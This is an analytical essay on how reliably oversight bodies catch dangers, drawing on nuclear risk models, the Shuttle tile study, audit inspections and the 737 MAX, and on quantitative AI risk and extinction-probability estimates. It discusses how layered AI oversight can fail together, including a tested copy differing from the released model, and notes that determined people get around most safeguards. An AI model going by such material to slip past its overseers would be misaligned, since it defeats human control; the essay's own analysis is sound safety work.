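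The NRC may be right about the cost, but a general risk evaluation can replace the aircraft assessment only if the people who carry it out think to include deliberate acts that cause large fires or explosions. Part 53 does not specifically require applicants to analyze such acts, and analysts have no failure records from which to estimate how often they will occur.

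## Attempts to measure the reliability of oversight bodies

A reactor's risk model contains failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, but usually none for the managers who schedule maintenance or the officials who review the model. This gap matters more for AI because its oversight layers are mostly people working in organizations. Political scientists and engineers have tried to model oversight bodies, and in a few fields one official body checks another's work and publishes how often it finds problems.

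### Redundant agencies and the power to say no

Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, argued that duplication often makes an organization reliable, although reformers of American government used to treat two agencies doing the same job as waste. He described an airline pilot who landed safely with a faulty rudder because other features of the aircraft could compensate. He also warned that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, in a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints.

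Landau borrowed the engineers' case for independent backups, which covers only missed dangers. An agency can also fail by blocking something safe. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA. If every unit must approve a launch, an unsafe launch has to get past all of them, but any one unit can stop a safe launch. If one unit's approval is enough, a safe launch is stopped only if every unit rejects it, but any one unit can let an unsafe launch through.

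If each of the three oversight layers independently misses 10 percent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 5 percent of safe ones, their overall error rates depend heavily on how many objections it takes to stop a release.

| Objections needed | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The layers are equally good in every row, but the share of dangerous models released varies by a factor of 270. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring two objections to block a release instead of one would release about 2.7 more dangerous models per 1,000 and avoid delaying about 122 safe ones. The one-objection rule is therefore worth having if one dangerous release is worse than about 45 needless delays. How to weigh dangerous releases against delays is a political judgment that measuring the layers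 cannot settle.

A layer may also have no power to stop anything. If an evaluator catches 90 percent of dangerous flaws and the developer acts on 80 percent of its warnings, only 72 percent of the flaws lead to action. Measuring only detection would give a miss rate of 10 percent, even though 28 percent of dangerous flaws reached the public.

### Putting management into a risk model

Analysts can include management in a PRA by tracing its effects through what workers do. In the 1990s Dean Murphy and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, engineers at Stanford, developed a method called System-Action-Management. The analyst models the physical system, lists the human actions that affect it, and then estimates how management changes the probability of each action:

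P(failure | management) = Σ P(failure | action) × P(action | management)

Suppose a review team misses 5 percent of dangerous flaws when it runs all its tests and 30 percent when it cuts testing short. On a comfortable schedule, it cuts testing short one time in ten, so it misses 7.5 percent overall. If a tight deadline makes it cut testing short half the time, it misses 17.5 percent.

An analyst could measure the 5 and 30 percent figures by planting flaws. The effect of the deadline is harder to measure because few employees will admit to skipping tests, so analysts usually ask experts to estimate it. Such a model is therefore more reliable for predicting whether a tighter deadline raises the miss rate than for predicting by how much.

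### The tiles of the Space Shuttle

Paté-Cornell had already used similar reasoning on a real system. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, she expected NASA to concentrate on the cause of that accident, but she wanted to "get the next one," she told Stanford News. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she recalls that astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat during reentry. NASA funded a study, which she and her student Paul Fischbeck carried out using data from the first 33 flights.

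Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

- A tile comes off, because debris hits it or its bond is poor.
- Neighboring tiles come off too.
- Heat burns through the exposed skin.
- The burn-through disables a critical system underneath.

A hypothetical example shows why they needed all four. Suppose tiles come off equally often in two zones. In the hotter zone, heat burns through after half of the patches are lost, but only 2 percent of those burn-throughs reach something critical, so one lost patch in 100 destroys the shuttle. In the cooler zone, heat burns through after only one loss in ten, but 80 percent of those burn-throughs reach something critical, so eight in 100 do. Engineers who looked only at temperature would inspect the hotter zone first, even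 though a lost patch in the cooler zone is eight times as likely to destroy the shuttle.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's study of the space shuttle's heat-shield tiles found that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. They traced part of the risk to management, including time pressure and high turnover among the technicians who bonded the tiles. They recommended that NASA check the bonds of the most critical tiles and keep insulation from breaking off the external fuel tank and boosters and hitting the tiles. They estimated that better maintenance could cut the risk from tile failure by about 70 percent.

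NASA received the report in December 1990 and adopted some of its recommendations on tile work, but foam insulation kept breaking off the tank. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on reentry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had possibly come off on every mission. It blamed the accident on blind spots in how the shuttle program looked at risk, as well as on the physical damage.

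The Columbia accident is decent evidence for the study's priorities, since the analysts had identified falling insulation as a danger more than twelve years earlier. It is weaker evidence for the model, because the foam broke a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge and the study covered only tiles. One accident also provides almost no evidence about whether the estimated probability of losing a shuttle to tile failure, roughly one in 1,000 flights, was correct. The accident doesn't show that a more exact figure would have helped either, because NASA already had the warning about insulation and had not solved the problem.

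### Audit firms and their inspectors

Company auditors are an oversight layer whose failure rates official bodies publish every year. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of each large audit firm's work. Its most widely quoted figure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

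| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

An auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct, so these figures are not miss rates. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits inspected at these six firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The other 311 companies did not necessarily have accurate accounts. The regulator, PCAOB, explains in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) that it often can't tell whether accounts are wrong, because it sees the auditor's files and public disclosures but not the company's own books. It also reviews only part of each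 audit. The true miss rate could therefore be well above one in 312, but the inspections can't show by how much.

The sample is also unrepresentative by design. Inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits in 2025. They chose 48 that looked risky and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. Over three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of 139 risk-based selections, or 28 percent, and in four of the 48 other audits, or 8 percent. EY's headline rates for 2023 and 2024 therefore probably overstate how often its ordinary audits were deficient. But inspectors selected too few audits at random to give a precise rate. Finding no deficiencies in 12 random audits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 percent.

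### A better auditor or a softer inspector

The fall in 2025 is too large to be luck. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary on a Columbia Law School site, puts the odds that random variation explains the Big Four's improvement at one in 14,000. This rules out chance but leaves several other explanations, since an inspection measures two things at once:

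observed deficiency rate = true deficiency rate × share of deficiencies that inspectors report

If a quarter of the selected audits were deficient in 2024 and inspectors reported 80 percent of the deficient ones, the observed deficiency rate would be 20 percent. That rate could then fall to 8 percent either because the true rate fell to 10 percent while inspectors still reported 80 percent of deficient audits, or because the true rate stayed at 25 percent and inspectors reported only 32 percent of them.

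The commentator suspects that the PCAOB's inspections have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Unlike a year earlier, the PCAOB published no study explaining the improvement. It also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms had successfully disputed findings. The commentator admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps such disputes secret.

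EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the Big Four's rate had already fallen from 26 to 20 percent under the previous board. But if the decline from 2022 to 2024 had continued at the same pace, the rate for 2025 would have been about 17 percent, and it was 8. The published figures don't show how much of the extra fall came from better audits. The improvement also does not seem to be part of a worldwide trend. According to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions found that problems in listed companies' audits had become more common since 2022.

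A second, independent team of inspectors could help estimate how many deficient audits the first team misses. Suppose one team finds ten deficient audits in a sample, another finds eight in the same sample, and four are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's cases, which suggests that it finds about half of all deficient audits, so the sample contains about 20. But if the teams tend to miss the same deficient audits, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low, so dependence between layers of oversight also distorts attempts to measure their reliability.

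Publishing scores changes what auditors do. An EY executive told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable and was very focused on improving it. CFO Brew's *Audit quality improved in 2024* (2025) reports that large firms also increased training and supervision, both changes a regulator would want. It adds that EY dropped 84 audit clients between January 2023 and August 2024 to help improve its audits, which may have left its staff more time for the remaining clients. But if the difficult clients moved to weaker firms, EY's score could improve while audit quality across the economy got worse.

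An AI evaluator with a published reliability score could improve it by finding more flaws, or by turning down unfamiliar kinds of models and testing only those it already knew how to test.

### The estimate after the first 737 MAX crash

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued an emergency directive on November 7 reminding pilots how to respond to such a failure. According to Aerospace America (2019), the directive did not mention MCAS.

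On December 3, 2018, the FAA's analysts completed an estimate of what would happen if the Boeing 737 MAX received no permanent fix. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives the result as more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. A review board in Seattle considered the estimate on December 11. The FAA expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the first crash and March 10, 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

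The analysis put the death toll at 2,920.9, Gizmodo Australia reported. The decimal place was false precision, since the whole result depended on an assumption that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, which he called catastrophic, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, former FAA engineer Robert Jones recalled how he chose a similar input for a different analysis. He asked several pilots how often crews would fail, and their answers varied hugely, so he settled on an average of one in 100.

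The committee spread the predicted crashes evenly over time and got about one every two years. This average overstates the danger in the months before the expected fix, when the fleet was less than a tenth of its eventual size. Assuming each of the 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, the estimate amounts to about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another crash with an average of 350 aircraft flying for seven months would be about 2 percent, or about 4 percent if the fleet's total flying time were half what this assumes.

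The 2 percent risk over seven months was about as high as the 0.02 crashes over a fleet's whole life at which, according to The Columbian, the FAA must at least issue a directive, though an official could still have found it tolerable. If one pilot in ten would have failed instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash before July would have been between 20 and 35 percent. The conclusion that the aircraft could safely fly until July therefore depended on the pilot failure rate, the least certain number in the analysis. Giving a range for that rate would have made this obvious.

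### Why the number did not ground the aircraft

In this case the numerical estimate was alarming and the officials' reassurance was qualitative, although the usual complaint is that officials use numerical estimates to reassure people. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two members of Congress, and he and his colleagues described the first crash as a "one-off." He later told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA would not say which senior officials had known about it.

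After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an outside review, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The FAA declined to discuss its analysis of the plane with the reviewers, but they found general weaknesses in the method. The decision guidance used only single central estimates and did not explain how to handle uncertainty, and there was no documented process for independent review. The reviewers recommended collecting more data, or giving more weight to safety margins and backup systems, when a case's uncertainty range crossed the safety limit.

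They also found that the Seattle office was oddly inconsistent in its use of qualitative criteria. Under its manual, staff had to consider matters such as whether a single failure could cause a catastrophe when deciding whether a condition was unsafe. But they used only two calculated figures to decide how urgently to act. The 737 MAX had the kind of weakness covered by the single-failure criterion, since one bad sensor could activate MCAS, and this had already helped cause one crash. That criterion could have supported grounding the aircraft even if everyone accepted the figure of one pilot in 100.

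Checking whether the FAA followed its procedures would not have exposed the problem with its oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX. HSToday reported that the transport department's inspector general found the agency's steps after the crashes consistent with its risk assessment process, but also found that the process needed improvement. An FAA office's draft review in early 2019 likewise found no violation of the rules in how the agency certified MCAS. Oversight bodies can therefore follow their procedures and still fail at their purpose, just as an audit firm can collect all the required evidence and still miss a fraud.

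The estimate was still useful in one way, because its assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly was specific enough to compare with simulator results. Bahrami's statement to the committee that pilots are part of the system and that "we rely on the pilots to do certain things" is hard to test. Critics attacked the 99-in-100 assumption as soon as the committee made the analysis public in December 2019.

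### When more overseers make each one less careful

Measuring existing layers won't show the effect of adding another, because people may behave differently once they have backup. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards could increase the risk.

Adding a guard may add a new cause of failure. If each guard has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being willing to help an attacker, increasing the force from 20 to 60 raises the chance of having at least one such insider from about 1 percent to about 3 percent. Similarly, giving another AI evaluator full access to a model adds an organization from which someone could steal it.

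Sagan also expected guards to do less if they thought others would cover for them, which he called social shirking. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which agencies choose how hard to work. In the model, several agencies do worse than one under some conditions.

Shirking has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of adding layers, at least if the layers fail independently. If a single layer working alone would miss 10 percent of dangerous flaws, three layers would do worse only if each missed more than 46 percent. With a beta factor of 0.1, the threshold is about 43 percent. More moderate shirking can still make the layers much less effective than expected. If each of three independent layers misses 20 percent instead of 10, the joint miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8 percent.

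Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. Three layers with a beta factor of 0.1 let through about a ninth as many dangerous flaws as one layer. If a developer relied on those layers and allowed nine times as many dangerous flaws into its models, it would cancel the benefit, even though each layer's miss rate stayed the same.

The evidence that any of this happens is limited. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggests other ways a larger force might weaken itself, such as making guards feel less valued, and cites interviews suggesting that these effects had occurred at some nuclear plants. He still thinks more guards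 might well bring a substantial benefit, and that such arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought.

Researchers could test for shirking in AI oversight by planting flaws for reviewers to find. They would tell some reviewers that no one else would check the system before release, and others that two more teams would. The difference in miss rates between the two groups would show how much reviewers relied on later teams to catch flaws.

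### Which quantities are worth measuring

The reliability of an institution is harder to measure than that of a pump. Institutions change their behavior in response to being scored, their staff and methods change, and people often disagree about whether a failure was theirs. For example, both Boeing and the FAA tended to blame the 737 MAX crashes on the pilots. An opponent of measurement could reasonably conclude that any published failure rate will soon be out of date or distorted.

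When nobody has measured an oversight body's reliability, people usually assume that it is doing its job if it has legal authority and qualified staff. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, and in more than 75 percent the year before. Without inspections, a brokerage's customers would have seen only a signed audit. These rates may not be representative of all brokerage audits, but they are still a good reason not to rely on the signature alone.

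This argument supports some measurements much better than others.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required work completed | Inspect a random sample of case files | The required work may not be enough |
| One layer's miss rate for a known kind of flaw | Plant flaws without warning the staff | New kinds of flaw may be harder to catch |
| False alarms | Have others re-examine releases that the layer stopped | The experts may disagree |
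| Warnings that led to action | Follow each warning to the final decision | Staff may stop putting warnings in writing |
| Joint miss rate | Test the best layer to get an upper limit | The true rate may be far lower |

Nuclear plants use a version of the second method. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, mock attackers with laser guns test the guards at each American plant about once every three years. These drills can expose a badly prepared force, but they are too infrequent to establish a precise failure rate.

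How organizations respond to warnings gets less attention than it deserves as a measure of oversight. In both the shuttle and 737 MAX cases, analysts had identified a serious danger before a fatal accident, so counting only the dangers they missed would have made the oversight look better than it was. Tracking what happened to each warning requires no estimate of rare events. An AI regulator could require developers to record every serious objection a reviewer raises and, if it is overruled, who overruled it and why.

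Selecting audits at random makes deficiency rates comparable from year to year, but it is a less efficient way to find problems. If the PCAOB had randomly selected all 256 of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2025 and found the same 8 percent deficient, it could have estimated the firms' overall rate to within about three percentage points. But at EY, inspectors have found deficiencies more than three times as often in audits chosen for their risk as in audits chosen at random. A regulator can reasonably spend most of its effort on the riskiest cases, provided it publishes the results of its random selections separately and keeps the method for choosing them the same.

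## Numerical risk estimates in AI governance

AI researchers have worked far more on estimating the damage AI might do than on estimating how reliably anyone would stop a dangerous model. Their methods for estimating damage are still the best guide to how someone might calculate a joint miss rate for AI, because both tasks would involve filling gaps in the records with expert guesses and combining those guesses into one figure.

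### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to estimate how much harm would follow. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organization. Their method has six steps:

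1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are typical and plausible.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
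4. For each quantity, they pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that shows how much help an AI could give.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer combines the estimates into a range for the total damage.

An invented ransomware scenario shows how the quantities combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
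|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $36 million |

No single quantity rises by more than 60 percent, but the expected damage is 3.6 times higher because the quantities are multiplied together. Errors multiply too, so if the experts had set each of the four AI figures 50 percent too high, the resulting estimate would be about five times the correct value.

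The fifth step takes the most work. Experts might have to estimate how likely a criminal gang would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a particular coding task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

Multiplying the best guesses together would give the wrong total, because people tend to report the most likely value and not the average. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues therefore fit a curve whose average is

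(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of attackers is 100 but the curve runs from 50 to 450, the average is 150. The computer draws a value from each curve, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Each round uses values from only one expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high results.

### What the cyberattack models found

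*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, using one benchmark of 40 hacking-competition puzzles and another of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, since AI could already write personalized emails and collect information about targets. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could solve all the tasks. The benchmarks can't be used to compare models that solve every task, which is a serious limit given how much AI has improved since October 2025.

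In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues think this was partly a side effect of how the estimators set their ranges. The ranges for attacks with AI were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original ranges without AI, which lowered the average by removing high values. In the earlier example, lowering the upper end of the range from 450 attackers to 150 would cut the average from 150 to 100, even with the most likely number still at 100.

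Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each was asked for about 50 estimates for that scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, simulating five invented cybersecurity experts.

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. If three quantities that are multiplied together are each 70 percent lower, the total is about 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated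 experts'. The human experts were not always careful. One apparently overlooked the estimate for attackers without AI and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers so that other experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is a good reason to publish them.

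### Networks and bands

Many companies' thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant." Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that the meaning of such words can shift as AI improves. They propose defining thresholds as probabilities and calculating them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others.

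Suppose there is an even chance that a new AI is good at hacking. If it is, an attacker who uses it has an 80 percent chance of breaking into a company's network and then an 80 percent chance of avoiding detection. If it isn't, both chances are 20 percent. Overall, each step has a 50 percent chance of success, so an analyst who multiplied the two chances would put the chance of both succeeding at 25 percent. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2², or 34 percent, because both steps depend on how good the AI is at hacking.

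A network also makes it easy to update estimates after an event. If an attacker using this AI breaks in, the probability that the AI is good at hacking rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the probability that the attacker avoids detection rises from 50 to 68 percent.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold. They argue that networks reduce false precision because each quantity has a range of possible values. That helps only if the ranges are wide enough, and those in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study were not. Large networks also need many inputs. If a quantity depends on five others, each with four possible states, someone has to supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations, usually with few records to consult.

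*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad probability bands, which may each span a factor of ten, rather than precise probabilities for rare or new kinds of harm. Assessors spend the time this saves looking for more dangers, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They work through a list of the AI's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature alone were as strong as it plausibly could be. They then trace the steps from the feature to the harm, and also work backward from possible harms to the features that could cause them.

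According to Murray and colleagues, this framework estimates likelihood as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying 50, 10 and 6 percent gives 0.3 percent, which falls in the band from 0.1 to 1 percent. Halving or doubling any one of the three values leaves the result in that band, so assessors don't have to argue about small differences.

Bands are less helpful near a boundary. If assessors disagreed about whether the beta factor for the three oversight layers was 0.05 or 0.3, they would put the joint miss rate at 0.6 or 3 percent, which would fall in different bands if the boundary were 1 percent. The framework also places each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity, so it can rank risks in the wrong order, as other risk matrices do. Wisakanto and colleagues keep different kinds of risk separate because they think a single score for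 a whole AI system would hide too much, and this also limits the harm from ranking errors.

### Dependence, missing scenarios and validation

The researchers who developed these competing methods have been fairly open about the methods' weaknesses. Several of them helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report by Jackson and colleagues on a workshop at which 22 experts discussed the state of the field. The report notes that most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption it calls "rarely justified." With n inputs, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45. Abilities in AI models tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it avoid detection.

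If the hacking example had ten steps instead of two, assuming independence would put the chance that all ten succeed at 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Because every step depends on the same AI, the true chance would be about 5.4 percent, roughly 55 times higher.

SaferAI's method avoids part of this problem. Its experts estimate the chance of each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. In the two-step example, a good expert would answer 50 percent and then 68 percent, and the product would be correct. But the method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. Estimating all 45 correlations in a ten-input model might not help, since each would be another guess. The workshop report favors keeping models small for this reason.

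Another weakness is that nobody can model every scenario. Many current estimates add up only a handful of scenarios, so they may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. If the limit were $1 billion in yearly damage, a sound estimate of $2 billion from nine scenarios would justify failing an AI model, but an estimate of $500 million would not justify passing it.

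The workshop participants could not agree on how to validate such models. The disasters the models describe have not happened, and the models exist to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts, for instance by comparing one input with a trial that measures how much an AI helps novice hackers. Murray and colleagues tried a simpler check of their estimates for attackers without AI. They secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention, but an expert who notices altered numbers can still share his colleagues' mistakes about the others.

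Simulated experts add another source of common-cause failure, because they use the same kind of technology as the systems whose risks they estimate. A language model that wrongly estimated how much AI can help criminals could repeat the error in all eight scenarios that it handled alone.

The workshop report is more hopeful about comparing precautions. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but the same result for which of three precautions would reduce it most. That shared result may matter more for a decision than the accuracy of either total, as long as the two models don't share an error.

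### The factor nobody has estimated

None of these models estimates how reliably a review team, an outside evaluator or a government institute catches dangerous flaws, and no other published model seems to do so. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, reasoning that determined people can currently get around most safeguards. They suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets that access.

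A joint miss rate could enter the calculation in the same way. In the invented ransomware scenario, AI adds $26 million a year to the damage. Suppose this happens only if a particular flaw gets past all three oversight layers. The expected addition is then $26,000 a year if the joint miss rate is 0.1 percent and $780,000 if it is 3 percent. The whole difference comes from raising the beta factor from zero to 0.3, and nobody has measured that factor for AI oversight bodies.

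A Bayesian network would suit this problem better than multiplying a chain of probabilities. "The test copy differs from the released model" could be one variable with arrows to all three layers. Analysts would still have to guess its probability, but the diagram would show that the layers can fail together.

### The argument against extinction probabilities

The best-known numbers in the AI debate are much broader estimates, made by individuals, of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they don't want governments to act on them. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, and that an estimate can't serve as that explanation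 unless the forecaster can justify it.

Forecasters usually justify a probability with records of similar events, called a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are almost no help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

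A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts because they understand how asteroid size relates to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the main unknowns are technological progress and how governments respond to it.

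This leaves personal judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, give these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

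| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The highest and lowest figures in the table differ by a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can't easily use forecasters' past scores to decide whom to believe, because the scores hardly show whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, one of whom never gives a probability below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the other gets the better score, an evaluator would need on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

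These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event also had a probability below 1 percent. Evaluators can therefore detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events when they can ask about many comparable events. They have none for extinction, so the argument about scoring depends heavily on the argument about reference classes.

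Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to social circles that worry about extinction, both of which could plausibly bias the estimates upward.

Their complaint about incentives is weaker. They point out that one common scoring rule penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is far too high, so an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of the range. But someone who thinks 1 percent and one in a million are equally likely to be right should answer about 0.5 percent, and the rule rewards that honest answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed why doubt about a tiny estimate should raise it.

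A defender of extinction forecasts could reply that governments can't avoid judging the risk, since a minister who ignores it is treating it as small. This is a good reason to think about the risk, but it doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy. Estimates that differ widely can still settle some decisions. A cheap precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1 percent is justified at both groups' medians in the tournament. An expensive one that is worthwhile only above 2 percent is justified at the AI experts' median but not at the superforecasters', so a minister who quotes only one median is in effect deciding whether to take the precaution.

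### Whether the argument reaches narrower estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about extinction, and their objections apply unevenly to smaller questions.

| Estimate | Similar past cases | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | None | No useful check |
| Yearly ransomware damage with AI | Many, but poorly reported | Compare it with later losses |
| One layer's miss rate for a known kind of flaw | As many as testers plant | Count the misses |
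| Joint miss rate of three layers | Very few | Plant hundreds or thousands of flaws |

Ransomware estimates can at least be checked against reported losses. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts AI will increase damage tenfold and reported losses barely change, the analysts should review their assumptions. The test is rough because victims often hide attacks and incident records rarely show whether the attacker used AI.

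Breaking a risk into parts helps only if someone can check the parts. An analyst who divided extinction into ten stages would have ten guesses instead of one. In the ransomware model, the number of past attacks comes at least partly from records, but the estimated effect of solving a hacking puzzle on a gang's success rests on the kind of personal judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. A joint miss rate for AI oversight would also combine measurement and judgment. Testers could measure each layer's own miss rate within months, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection hardly applies to those rates, but it applies almost fully to the beta factor.

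### Numbers in AI politics so far

There is much less evidence of political misuse of risk estimates for AI than for nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that among people who work on AI safety, stating a high probability of doom seems to have become a way of showing commitment to the cause. This is a reason to distrust the numbers, but it is very different from a government agency promoting a misleading chart. The numbers in California's law on advanced AI define how large a catastrophe must be (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage), not how likely it may be.

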